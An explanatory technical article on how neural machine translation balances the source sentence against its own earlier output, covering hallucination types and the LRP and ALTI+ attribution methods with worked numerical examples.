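# How much a neural translation draws on the source sentence and on its own earlier output

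## The two inputs to every translated word

Neural machine translation uses a neural network trained on large collections of sentences paired with human translations. The network writes its translation from left to right, one token at a time (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). Each new token depends on two inputs, the source sentence (the text in the original language) and the target prefix (the part of the translation written so far). Good translation needs both because the source supplies the content, while the prefix keeps the grammar consistent and shows how much of that content the network has already translated.

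The balance between the two inputs matters because a network that draws too little on the source can produce a well-formed sentence unrelated to it. From 2020 onwards, researchers developed methods to measure this balance and then tried to use the measurements to detect bad translations.

### From a source sentence to the next token

Most of this research concerns the encoder-decoder Transformer. The Transformer is a network design from 2017 built around attention, an operation that lets the vector at one position take in information from the vectors at other positions. An encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. In the notation of Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, x stands for the source sentence and y_1 to y_T for the tokens of the translation. The model gives a whole translation the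 probability

P(y | x) = P(y_1 | y_<1, x) × P(y_2 | y_<2, x) × … × P(y_T | y_<T, x)

Here y_<t means all the output tokens before token t, beginning with a start symbol. Each factor P(y_t | y_<t, x) corresponds to generating one token, and it depends on both inputs, the earlier output y_<t and the source sentence x.

Take the German sentence "Schaue um dich herum.", which means "Look around you.", and suppose that the decoder has so far written "Look around".

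The encoder has already turned every source token, including the full stop and an end-of-sentence symbol (the EOS token), into a vector and passed the vectors through a stack of layers. Self-attention in each layer mixes information between positions, so the vector at "dich" also contains information from "Schaue" and "herum". In a six-layer German–English model, Ferrando and colleagues estimated that 41% of the final vector at a position came from the source token at that position, and the rest from the other tokens. The encoder outputs one vector per source token, e_1 to e_J, and these stay fixed while the decoder generates the translation.

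Each decoder layer contains two attention blocks. The self-attention block gathers information from the start symbol, "Look" and "around", and adds the result to the vector at the newest position. This addition is a residual connection, a path that adds a block's input to its output, so that the block adjusts the vector instead of replacing it. Call the outcome s. The cross-attention block then reads the encoder's output. It forms a weighted sum over e_1 to e_J, with weights that depend on s, and a second residual connection adds s back in:

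layer output = LN(cross-attention(e_1, …, e_J) + s)

LN is layer normalisation, a rescaling step. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the newest position into a probability for every token in the target vocabulary. A well-trained model gives "you" a high probability. The decoder appends "you" to the prefix and repeats the process for the full stop and for the EOS token, which ends the translation.

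The sum inside those brackets combines the two inputs. Source information can enter the decoder only through the cross-attention term. Prefix information arrives in s, which the residual connection always carries past cross-attention. In the first layer, s contains only prefix information. From the second layer up, it also contains source information added by lower layers, so looking at the top layer alone is not enough to determine the balance between the two inputs. The architecture does not fix the relative size of the two terms.

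### Fluent text from the prefix alone

A decoder learns to continue its own text during training, when the network receives the correct preceding words and adjusts its weights to make the correct next word more probable. Often the preceding words are enough to predict the next one. In one Spanish–English example, Ferrando and colleagues traced the prediction of "for" to an earlier "thanks", and that of "into" to "introducing". Someone who knows English could reasonably guess "you" after "Look around" without seeing the German. If the cross-attention term contributes nothing useful, the decoder is in effect a language model, which predicts each word from the words before it, so its output can still be fluent.

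Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, documented output of this sort. Their models were recurrent networks, not Transformers, but they had an encoder, a decoder with attention, and the same two inputs. Koehn and Knowles trained separate German–English systems on legal, medical, software, Koran and subtitle text, and gave each one the sentence "Schaue um dich herum." The subtitle system produced "Look around you." The software system produced "Switches to paused." and the Koran system "Take heed of your own souls." An older statistical system trained on medical text produced "Schaue by dich around," an error any reader would notice. Scarce training data had a similar effect on the neural models. An English–Spanish model trained on about 0.4 million words turned a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into a Spanish phrase about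 a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination.

Koehn and Knowles concluded that neural systems sacrifice adequacy (preserving the source's meaning) for fluency when they translate text outside their training domain. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, saw the same pattern in German–English and German–Romansh. They identified fluent translations unrelated to the source as a key reason quality falls on unfamiliar text.

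*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018, usually cited as Lee et al.) found signs of these failures in the attention matrix and in the stability of the decoder. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) summarized this and related work as showing that almost all the attention in such cases falls on source tokens that carry little information, namely the EOS token and punctuation. That looks very much like a decoder relying on its prefix, and researchers commonly blamed the failures on too strong an influence of the prefix.

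Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, proposed that the prefix might gain such influence because of exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use. In ordinary training the model sees only correct prefixes, but in use it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. It could therefore rely on a bad prefix as heavily as on a good one. Wang and Sennrich found that exposure bias was partly responsible for hallucinations on text from unfamiliar domains, and that a training method that avoids it reduced these hallucinations.

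All of this evidence was circumstantial. As Voita and colleagues pointed out, Wang and Sennrich had not directly measured over-reliance on the prefix. There were also other possible explanations. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, reproduced two common kinds of hallucination by adding particular patterns of noise to the training corpus. They also noted that the 2018 team's attempts to develop remedies based on the idea of an unstable decoder had been inconclusive. Both explanations could be true, since a bad corpus could cause the prefix to dominate, but determining whether it dominates in a given translation requires measuring its influence.

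### Hallucinations, mistranslations and omissions

In machine translation, a hallucination is a translation, or part of one, whose content is unrelated to the source. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) note in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* that the field has overlapping definitions but no canonical taxonomy. They use the three categories from *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* by Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022). In a fully detached hallucination, the source supports none of the content. In a strongly detached one, the source doesn't support a significant part of the content, but the translation keeps something from the source. An oscillatory hallucination erroneously repeats words or phrases. The examples below come from a Transformer that Guerreiro and colleagues trained on German–English news data.

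| Kind | Gist of the German source | Output of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | Move into the rooms, open the windows on the view, breathe deeply, marvel | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." |
| Strongly detached | In Stockholm above all, bus and underground tickets cost too much | "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station." |
| Oscillatory | When the rules make a compromise impossible, one speaks of aporia | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." |

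The categories overlap somewhat, since an oscillatory output can also be fully or partly detached from the source (the word "aporia" does come from it). Guerreiro and colleagues did not divide the oscillatory group further because it was small.

Mistranslations fall outside the definition, however serious they are. One of Koehn and Knowles's systems translated a German clause about police closing in on a man as "police stabbed him". The German verb had not appeared in its training data. The output badly misinforms the reader, but it is still recognisably an attempt at that clause, with the police and the man in their places. Guerreiro and colleagues likewise treat wrongly translated names as critical errors in a commercial system but not as hallucinations, because they come from a failed attempt to translate something in the source. Omission, which the literature calls undergeneration, is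 also distinct, because an incomplete translation leaves out part of the source without necessarily adding anything unsupported. Some earlier authors counted omissions as hallucinations, so figures from different papers do not always refer to the same thing.

"Detached" can describe either the translated text or the model's computation, and the difference matters for everything built on this taxonomy. Professional translators assigned the labels by comparing the output with the source, which does not establish that the decoder drew little on the encoder while generating the translation. Guerreiro and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work. It is a plausible hypothesis that the two kinds of detachment occur together, and Dale and colleagues took it as their reason for trying to detect hallucinations by measuring the source's influence.

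### Source contribution as a share

The quantity they measured is the source contribution. Suppose that a method can divide the credit for a prediction among all the input tokens. Following Voita and colleagues, write R_t(x_i) for the part that goes to source token i at step t, and R_t(y_j) for the part that goes to the earlier target token j. Then

R_t(source) = the sum of R_t(x_i) over all source tokens

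R_t(prefix) = the sum of R_t(y_j) over all tokens already written

R_t(source) + R_t(prefix) = 1

The source contribution is a share between 0 and 1, and the prefix contribution is the rest. The first token of a translation has a source contribution of exactly 1 because there are no earlier tokens. Voita and colleagues calculated these shares with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score of a prediction back through the network to the inputs. Ferrando and colleagues used ALTI+, which estimates contributions layer by layer and combines them. The two methods calculate contributions differently, so a share of 0.6 from one is not necessarily equivalent to 0.6 from the other.

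Because the two shares must add up to 1, a change in one always changes the other. If influence could be measured in absolute units, and the source had 6 units and the prefix 2 (the numbers are invented), the source contribution would be 6/8, or 0.75. If the source's influence dropped to 2 units, its share would fall to 0.5. It would also fall to 0.5 if the source stayed at 6 units and the prefix rose to 6. In the first case, the decoder uses the source less. In the second, it uses the source as much as before but draws more on what it has already written, as might happen halfway through a set phrase. The share would stay at 0.75 if both influences halved. A low source contribution therefore means that the prefix outweighs the source according to the method used, but it doesn't show which of the two changed.

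### Why attention weights do not give this share

Cross-attention weights cannot tell us how much the next word depends on the source sentence rather than on the earlier output. At every step, each attention head gives every source token a weight, and these weights are forced to add up to 1. The total is the same whether the next word depends entirely on the German or follows from "Look around" with no help from the German, so it is also the same in a faithful translation and in a hallucination.

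The attention weights do not include the residual path. In the formula for the decoder layer, the residual term s is added without an attention weight, so the weights can be used to compare source tokens with one another but not with the prefix.

Attention weights can mislead even as a ranking of source words, as Koehn and Knowles found with their recurrent models. They checked how often the source word with the most attention was the one a standard word-alignment tool had matched to the output word. This happened between 72.5% and 78.0% of the time for five language directions, but 14.9% of the time for German–English. In their example, every alignment was off by one position, although the translations were of high quality.

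A token's contribution also depends on the size of the vector that its attention weight multiplies. Ferrando and colleagues report that the vectors which cross-attention takes from the EOS token and the final punctuation mark have almost zero length, so a large weight on them adds almost nothing to the sum. In nearly every decoder layer of their German–English model, more attention to the EOS token coincided with a larger contribution from the residual connection. They conclude that these tokens let the model skip the source and pass prefix information through.

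Guerreiro and colleagues tested whether heavy attention to the EOS token is a good sign of hallucination, as several earlier papers had assumed, and found that almost all the translations it flagged were correct. This is consistent with a finding by Ferrando and colleagues that attention to these closing tokens tends to rise at particles, postpositions and the last piece of a word that the tokeniser has split, all of which depend heavily on the prefix even in good translations.

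## Relevance propagation from the prediction back to the inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the model's score for its prediction among the inputs. Bach and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 to find which pixels had led an image classifier to its answer. Voita and colleagues chose it for translation because the inputs' shares add up to the model's score. Most other methods score each token's importance separately, so their scores are not shares of a common total.

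Ma, Li and Koehn took a different approach in 2018, training a second decoder with the encoder's output masked and comparing its predictions with those of the ordinary decoder. Voita and colleagues objected that a second decoder may learn to make similar predictions without the source even when the ordinary decoder uses it.

### Conservation and messages

Each layer of a neural network holds a list of numbers, known as neurons. LRP gives every neuron a relevance, which is its part of the final score f, and requires the relevances in each layer to have the same total:

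f = … = sum of R_i^(l+1) = sum of R_i^(l) = … = sum of R_i^(1)

Layer 1 contains the inputs. This requirement is the conservation principle. To get from one layer to the layer below, LRP splits the relevance of each upper neuron j into messages, one for each neuron i that feeds into it:

R_(i←j) = v_ij × R_j, where the v_ij add up to 1 over all i

The relevance of neuron i is the sum of the messages it receives from the layer above.

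Conservation does not determine the fractions v_ij. A rule that always sent all the relevance to the source would satisfy it. The result therefore depends on how the fractions are chosen, and most disagreement about LRP concerns this choice.

The simplest choice is to divide a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each added to its value. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, an early application of LRP to translation. They trained a recurrent network with attention on 1.25 million Chinese–English sentence pairs.

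Proportional division becomes awkward when some inputs are negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron receives +3 from the source, +1 from one prefix token and −2 from another. Its value is 2, so the source gets 3/2, or 150%, and the prefix gets −1/2, or −50%. The parts still add up to 100%, but they no longer make sense as shares.

Ding and colleagues left the relevances unnormalised and used them to examine particular errors. One output began "in the history of the history of the history of the americans". For the second "history", the most relevant words were the Chinese words for "American" and "history" and the English "the" just before it. Ding and colleagues concluded that the earlier output, along with faulty attention, had helped to cause the repetition. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an earlier paper by Voita and other colleagues, used LRP on a Transformer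 to rank the encoder's attention heads. It stopped the propagation at the encoder layer being examined, so it gave no contributions for the input tokens.

### The αβ-rule

To obtain shares, Voita and colleagues used a rule that keeps relevance from becoming negative. The αβ-rule divides the positive and the negative inputs to a neuron separately:

R_(i←j) = R_j × (α × z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ + β × z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻), where α + β = 1

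Here z_ij is the value of neuron i multiplied by the weight of its connection to neuron j. The term z_ij⁺ equals z_ij when z_ij is positive and 0 otherwise, and z_ij⁻ does the same for negative values. The denominators z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ are the sums of neuron j's positive and negative inputs, including its bias (a constant that it always adds). The minus signs in the second fraction cancel, so both fractions are positive. The bias also receives some of the relevance, so Bach and colleagues treated it as one more input to keep the total constant.

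The same invented neuron, with +3 from the source and +1 and −2 from the prefix, shows how much depends on α and β.

| Setting | Source | Prefix |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0 | 3/4 = 75% | 1/4 = 25% |
| α = β = ½ | ½ × 3/4 = 37.5% | ½ × 1/4 + ½ × 2/2 = 62.5% |

The neuron is the same in both rows, yet the source dominates in one and the prefix in the other. In a real network with many thousands of neurons, the differences between settings might accumulate or partly cancel. Voita and colleagues published source contributions only for α = 1, β = 0, so their paper doesn't show how much the results would change under other settings.

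They explain in a footnote that they chose this setting because, in preliminary experiments, contribution heatmaps made with α = β = ½ did not show reasonable patterns.

That is a rather weak reason, because a heatmap looks reasonable when it matches what people expect, such as each French word drawing mainly on the English word it translates. Looking at heatmaps can expose a setting that produces noise, but it can't show whether the source should get 75% or 37.5%, because nobody knows the right balance in advance. A more informative test would change the inputs and check whether the prediction changes as the relevances imply. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) ran tests of this kind on later LRP rules in *AttnLRP*, replacing the most relevant tokens first and measuring how quickly the model's score fell.

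A better argument for α = 1, β = 0 comes from the second row of the table, where the −2 adds 50 percentage points to the prefix's share even though it lowered the neuron's value. If relevance is supposed to explain why the score was high, it is hard to defend counting a negative contribution as if it were positive.

But the chosen setting also has a drawback, because it assigns no relevance to negative inputs. Suppose a prefix token suppresses a neuron that would otherwise have lowered the predicted word's score. The token has helped the prediction but receives no relevance, since LRP with α = 1, β = 0 follows only chains of positive inputs. The resulting source contribution is the source's share of the support that passes through these chains, and it leaves out any influence that works by suppression.

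### Softmax, layer normalisation and residual connections

The αβ-rule depends on how much each input added, which is clear when a neuron computes a weighted sum. If an activation function acts on one neuron at a time, all the relevance goes to its single input. Attention is harder because it uses the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Raising one score changes all the weights, so no weight is a sum of separate amounts from the scores. Layer normalisation has the same problem.

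Voita and colleagues approximated these operations with a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function with a straight-line estimate. For a function f with n inputs, the amount they assigned to input i was

z_ij = f(x̂)/n + (∂f/∂x_i) × (x_i − x̂_i)

The slope ∂f/∂x_i is taken at the actual input x, and the reference point x̂ is a vector of zeros. Each input therefore gets an equal part of the value that f has when all the inputs are zero, plus its own value times the slope. The αβ-rule then uses these amounts as usual.

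In a softmax over two attention scores, 2 and 0, the first gets a weight of about 0.88. That weight would be 0.5 if both scores were zero, and half of this goes to each score, so each starts with 0.25. The slope for the first score is about 0.105, which multiplied by 2 adds 0.21. The second score adds nothing because its value is 0. The totals, 0.46 and 0.25, add up to 0.71 instead of 0.88 because the expansion is approximate. The αβ-rule divides each total by their sum, so the first score gets 65% of the relevance, the second gets 35%, and none is lost.

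Voita and colleagues also used the expansion for residual connections, which add two vectors. The sum is 0 when both vectors are zero, and its slope with respect to each is 1, so each vector's contribution is its own value. Around cross-attention, relevance is divided component by component between the cross-attention output and s, the vector that carries the prefix information. If cross-attention supplies +3 to a component and s supplies +1, cross-attention gets 75% of that component's relevance. If s supplies −2 instead, cross-attention gets all of it.

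### From the top-scoring token to the source tokens

In the earlier example, where the decoder has written "Look around" and gives its highest score to "you", LRP begins with the logit of "you", the raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Voita and colleagues always started from the token with the highest logit, even when the prefix came from a human translation that continued with a different word. The contributions therefore explain the logit of the model's top token, which may not be the next token in the human translation, and they don't compare that logit with those of other tokens.

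The relevance passes from the logit down through the feed-forward network of the top decoder layer to the residual connection around cross-attention, where it divides. The part assigned to s stays in the decoder and moves through self-attention to the vectors for the earlier tokens in the layer below. Most of the part assigned to cross-attention goes to the encoder's output vectors, but some returns to s because s helps determine the attention weights. Voita and colleagues describe the relevance that reaches the encoder as leaking out of the decoder.

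The same thing happens in each of the model's six decoder layers. Whatever relevance remains after the lowest layer goes to the prefix tokens. LRP then passes all the relevance that reached the encoder down through the encoder's layers to the source tokens. A token's contribution is the total relevance of the 512 neurons in its input vector.

Suppose a decoder has three layers and the logit starts with a relevance of 1. If the top layer passes 0.3 to the encoder, the middle layer 0.2 and the bottom layer 0.1, the source contributes 0.6 and the prefix the remaining 0.4. Propagation through the encoder only divides the 0.6 among the German words and punctuation. As long as the encoder's propagation rules conserve relevance, they don't affect the balance between source and prefix, which depends on the decoder.

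Because relevance leaks out of the decoder, the total relevance within a decoder layer falls from one layer to the next. Relevance is conserved across all the tokens together, as Tourni and Wijaya (2023) also point out in *An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*. Voita and colleagues set the logit's relevance to 1, so R_t(source) + R_t(prefix) = 1.

The source contribution at the first step is 1 by definition, so this value is not evidence of how the model produces the first word. Many decoders receive a start symbol at that step, and a method that counted the symbol as part of the prefix could give a source contribution below 1.

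The convention that the first token has a source contribution of 1 affects averages over a translation. If every later token has a source contribution of 0.6, the average is 0.68 for a translation of 5 tokens and about 0.62 for one of 25, so the shorter translation seems to use the source more. Voita and colleagues avoided this by starting their graphs of contributions at each step from the second token.

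### Computational cost

Each predicted token needs its own propagation because each has its own logit. Voita and colleagues give no timings, but a typical evaluation set in their experiments contained 1,000 sentence pairs, each with 20 source tokens and 23 target tokens. Without the first token of each translation, that requires 22,000 backward passes through the network for one model under one condition.

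Ding and colleagues noted that computing relevance takes more work than computing attention because it involves every neuron, and they suggested parallel processing and caching as remedies. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a study of failures in large language models, handles several target tokens at once. It places identical copies of a layer's hidden states in one batch and propagates relevance from a different target token in each copy. This reduces the number of separate passes, but the computer still has to process every copy.

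LRP needs less computation than methods that disturb the input. For a single prediction, Achtibat and colleagues report that a memory-saving version of LRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas a method that disturbs each input token in turn needs one forward pass per token. The difference is smaller for a complete translation. One forward pass over a finished translation gives the model's predictions at every position, so blanking out each of the 20 source tokens and 22 prefix tokens in turn takes 42 forward passes. LRP takes 22 backward passes for the same sentence, and each backward pass needs more computation than a forward pass.

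Programming the rules is also laborious because every type of operation in the network needs one, and mistakes are easy to miss. Voita and colleagues thank Wenxu Li for noticing an error in the first version of their code.

### Later rules for attention and normalisation

In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues proposed AttnLRP, which replaces the rules for matrix products, softmax and layer normalisation. They also criticised the 2021 rules.

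One criticism concerns whether relevance is conserved. An attention block multiplies attention weights by value vectors (the vectors that attention averages), and both depend on the input. Voita and colleagues treated this product as linear. Achtibat and colleagues prove that if the ordinary rule is applied to the weights with the values held fixed, and then to the values with the weights held fixed, each receives the full relevance, so the total roughly doubles. AttnLRP instead gives half to each.

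Doubling could distort the source contribution. Suppose the relevance at a residual connection splits evenly, with 0.5 going to cross-attention and 0.5 to s. If the attention block then passes on 1.0 instead of 0.5, the total becomes 1.5, and after rescaling to 1 the cross-attention branch holds two thirds instead of half. Rescaling inside each attention block would prevent this, but Voita and colleagues' paper doesn't describe such a step. The direction of the overall error is hard to predict, because the decoder's self-attention blocks would inflate the prefix's relevance too.

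The other criticism is numerical instability. In the softmax example above, the score of 0 received 35% of the relevance entirely from the constant part of the expansion. If the next step down divides by that score, it divides by a number close to zero and the result becomes extremely large. Achtibat and colleagues showed this on LLaMa 2-7b, a language model, where the relevances reached about 10^15 in size instead of staying between −4 and 4.

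This demonstration doesn't carry over directly to the translation results. Achtibat and colleagues changed only the softmax rule and kept AttnLRP's rules, which divide relevance in proportion to the net sum, everywhere else. With α = 1, β = 0, the divisor is the sum of the positive inputs alone and each input gets a fraction between 0 and 1, so the formulas that Voita and colleagues published should not blow up in this way. Achtibat and colleagues report no accuracy scores for the 2021 variant, which they say they left out of their comparisons because it was unstable in preliminary experiments.

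AttnLRP's own softmax rule keeps the slopes and lets the constant part absorb the rest:

new R_i = x_i × (R_i − s_i × sum of all R_j)

Here x_i is a score and s_i is the weight that softmax gives it. If the first weight in the example has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the score of 2 receives a relevance of 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the score of 0 receives none. The remaining 0.76 goes to the constant and is not propagated further.

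Ali and colleagues showed in 2022 that the same approach fails for layer normalisation, because the constant part would absorb about 99% of the relevance. They instead treated the number the layer divides by as fixed, so that relevance passes through the normalisation unchanged, and AttnLRP adopts this rule. They also treated the attention weights as fixed, which AttnLRP does not. In a translation model, fixed weights would send all the relevance that enters cross-attention to the encoder and none back to s, which would tend to raise the source contribution.

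The attention rules seem to matter more in some networks than in others. Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with the method of Ali and colleagues on a question-answering task, checking how often the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer. On Mixtral 8x7b, whose layers contain additional non-linear parts, AttnLRP scored 96% and the older method 50%. On Flan-T5-XL, which is an encoder-decoder like the translation models, the scores were 94% and 91%. The small gap is mildly reassuring, but locating an answer in a passage is a different task from dividing credit between a source and a prefix.

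Later work has not settled on one set of propagation rules. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations of Ali and colleagues' method left out propagation through feed-forward blocks. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that the rules should also assign relevance to information about word positions.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) makes a more basic objection to AttnLRP. It argues that the rule for products violates implementation invariance, the principle that two networks computing the same function should get the same attributions. The rule splits relevance equally between the two factors in each multiplication. If a network computes (a × b) × c, then a and b each get a quarter of the relevance and c gets half. If it computes a × (b × c), then a gets half, even though the product is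 the same.

In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) define rules for 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, so that LRP can run on a new architecture without custom code. They tested the system on Flan-T5-large, again with question answering. For additions, they suggest splitting relevance in proportion to absolute size. Applied to all three inputs of the invented neuron, this would give the source yet another share, 3/6 or 50%.

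### Source contributions under the newer rules

Nobody appears to have recomputed Voita and colleagues' source contributions with AttnLRP or its successors. Later translation studies that built on their work kept the 2021 method. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues used it with α = 1, β = 0 on English–Chinese and German–English models in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023). Tourni and Wijaya followed the same procedure for models trained partly or wholly without paired translations.

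*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025), a study of gender-neutral translation by large language models, comes closest to a recomputation. It applies AttnLRP to the parts of a prompt, including the instructions, the example translations and the source sentence. One of its measures is how often tokens from each part rank among the ten highest scores, which does not divide the whole prediction among the parts.

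Software may be one obstacle, since AttnLRP's public library supported no encoder-decoder for text when Lee and Millan Arias listed its architectures. The newer rules also don't produce shares directly. AttnLRP allows negative relevance, as in the division into 150% and −50%, and its softmax rule lets constants absorb some relevance. Anyone wanting a source contribution between 0 and 1 would have to decide how to handle both, and that decision could change the balance just as the choice of α and β does.

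## ALTI+ and the layer-by-layer calculation of contributions

ALTI+ tracks the input tokens forward through the network to the last decoder layer, whereas LRP starts from a predicted word and works back to the inputs. ALTI+ doesn't use the predicted word. In each attention block, it estimates how much of the output vector came from each incoming vector, and it multiplies these estimates along every path through the model.

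Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà introduced ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022). It was designed for encoder-only models such as BERT, a language model often used to classify text. In the same year, Ferrando and colleagues extended it to encoder-decoder translation models as ALTI+. They wanted to explain single predictions, and noted that Voita and colleagues had used LRP only for averages over a whole dataset.

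### An attention block as a sum of vectors

An attention block takes in one vector per token, x_1 to x_J, and produces a new vector for each position. At position i it computes

output_i = LN(F_i(x_1) + … + F_i(x_J) + b + x_i)

F_i(x_j) is the vector x_j multiplied by the block's learned weights and by the attention weight that links position i to token j. The term b is a learned constant, and the final x_i comes from the residual connection.

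Inside the brackets every token has its own term, so it would be easy to compare the terms if layer normalisation did not come afterwards. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each component by a learned factor and adds another learned constant. Only the division depends on all the terms at once. After the model has processed a sentence, however, the standard deviation is a known number, and it divides every term alike. The block's output is therefore still a sum:

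output_i = T_i(x_1) + … + T_i(x_J) + constants

Here T_i(x_j) is the term for token j after the subtraction and scaling. T_i(x_i) also includes the residual. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) proposed this decomposition, and ALTI builds on it.

The equation is exact because its terms add up to the vector that the model computed. The approximation is to treat each term as the whole influence of its token. The tokens also affect the attention weights and the standard deviation, which the decomposition treats as fixed. In cross-attention, for example, the weights depend on s, the vector that carries the prefix information. If the prefix "Look around" leads the decoder to attend to "dich" rather than "Schaue", the decomposition counts everything that "dich" adds as a source contribution and leaves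 out the prefix's effect on the weights. This probably raises the source contribution somewhat, as fixed attention weights would in LRP.

### Distance from the output

The next step is to turn the terms into shares. Kobayashi and colleagues had used the Euclidean length of each term, but Ferrando and colleagues gave two arguments against this in the ALTI paper. First, length ignores direction, and the transformed vectors point in many directions, especially in the lower layers, so a long vector may point away from the output. Second, a few components of these vectors are disproportionately large, and Euclidean length squares them, so they dominate the result.

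ALTI instead measures how close each term lies to the output. The Manhattan distance d_ij between the output and T_i(x_j) is the sum of the absolute differences between their components. With ‖y_i‖ for the sum of the absolute components of the output itself, the share of token j is

c_ij = max(0, ‖y_i‖ − d_ij) / sum over k of max(0, ‖y_i‖ − d_ik)

A vector of zeros adds nothing to the output and lies at a distance of ‖y_i‖ from it, so its share is 0. The cut-off at zero also gives a share of 0 to any vector that lies farther away. Dividing by the total makes the shares add up to 1. The constants get no share.

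In this invented example, a simplified cross-attention block with no normalisation or constants adds two source vectors, (2, 1) and (−1, 0), to a residual of (1, 1). The sum is (2, 2), so ‖y‖ is 4.

| Vector | Distance from (2, 2) | 4 minus the distance | ALTI+ share | Share by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source (2, 1) | 0 + 1 = 1 | 3 | 3/5 = 0.6 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| Source (−1, 0) | 3 + 2 = 5 | −1, set to 0 | 0 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
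| Residual (1, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | 2/5 = 0.4 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

The last column measures length as the sum of absolute components, so it differs from the ALTI+ column only in using length instead of distance. The source gets 0.6 by distance and 0.67 by length. The difference comes from the vector (−1, 0), which points away from the output. The length measure counts this vector as a contribution by the source, while ALTI+ counts it as zero. Without the cut-off, the ALTI+ shares would be 0.75, −0.25 and 0.5.

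Measuring contributions by distance penalises a vector as much for overshooting the output as for falling short of it, an odd consequence that Ferrando and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose that the three vectors are (3, 3), (−2, −2) and (1, 1), which also add up to (2, 2). The first and the last are both at a distance of 2 from the output, so each gets a share of 0.5, although one is three times as long as the other. A vector of (4, 4) would get nothing, just like a vector of zeros. How much this matters depends on how often large vectors cancel each other out in trained models.

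The ALTI paper contains some indirect evidence that distance works better than length. Ferrando and colleagues deleted the tokens that each measure ranked highest and recorded how far the probability of the model's answer fell. For BERT on short film-review sentences, the score was 0.134 with vector lengths, 0.300 with Euclidean distance and 0.317 with Manhattan distance. So most of the improvement came from replacing length with distance, and using Manhattan distance added little. On a grammar task, Euclidean distance scored slightly higher than Manhattan distance, at 0.374 against 0.372. These tests used classifiers and measured how well each method ranked tokens, so a method could do well on them and still get the size of the shares wrong.

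### Paths through the encoder

The shares in each block refer to the vectors that enter it. Above the first layer, these vectors are already mixtures of several tokens, so ALTI uses attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, to trace them back to the input tokens. Rollout treats the network as a graph in which each vector is linked to the vectors in the layer below. It multiplies the weights along each path from an input token to a given vector, then adds up the products.

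Abnar and Zuidema used attention weights for the links and assumed that the residual connection always accounted for half of the total. In the masked language models that Kobayashi and colleagues examined, however, considerably less than half of the output came from other tokens. ALTI instead weights the links by its measured shares.

Take a sentence of two tokens, and suppose that in each layer every vector keeps 0.7 of itself and takes 0.3 from the other. After two layers, the first token has reached its own position along two paths. It stayed in place twice (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), or it moved to the other position and back (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). Its share there is 0.58. For a whole sentence, multiplying the matrices of shares does the same calculation:

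C_enc = C^L × … × C^2 × C^1

Each row of C_enc describes one of the encoder's output vectors, and its entries add up to 1.

By this calculation, a token's contribution to its own position was 41% in the six-layer German–English model and more than 47% in M2M, a twelve-layer multilingual model. Ferrando and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Brunner and colleagues, whose gradient-based method gave about 10% in another encoder, although a simple classifier could still identify the original token 93% of the time. The models were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the method itself strongly affects such shares.

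Multiplication also assumes that every vector is a uniform blend. If a vector consists of 60% "dich" and 40% "Schaue", and the next layer takes half of its output from that vector, the product assigns 30% to "dich" and 20% to "Schaue". But a real layer's weights can pick up the components that hold information about "dich" and ignore the others. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this assumption in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* and note that other rollout methods share it.

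### Source and prefix shares in the decoder

Rollout couldn't be applied directly to translation models because cross-attention brings encoder vectors into the decoder's chain of layers. ALTI+ solves this by using two steps to divide each decoder layer.

In the earlier example, the decoder has written "Look around". The self-attention block combines the vectors for the start symbol, "Look" and "around" into s, with shares of, say, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The cross-attention block then combines the encoder's vectors with s, which arrives through the residual connection. If this is the block from the table, the source vectors contribute 0.6 in total and s contributes 0.4.

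Since s came from the three prefix positions, ALTI+ divides the 0.4 among them in the same proportions as in the self-attention block. The start symbol gets 0.08, "Look" gets 0.12 and "around" gets 0.20. Together with the 0.6 for the source, these add up to 1.

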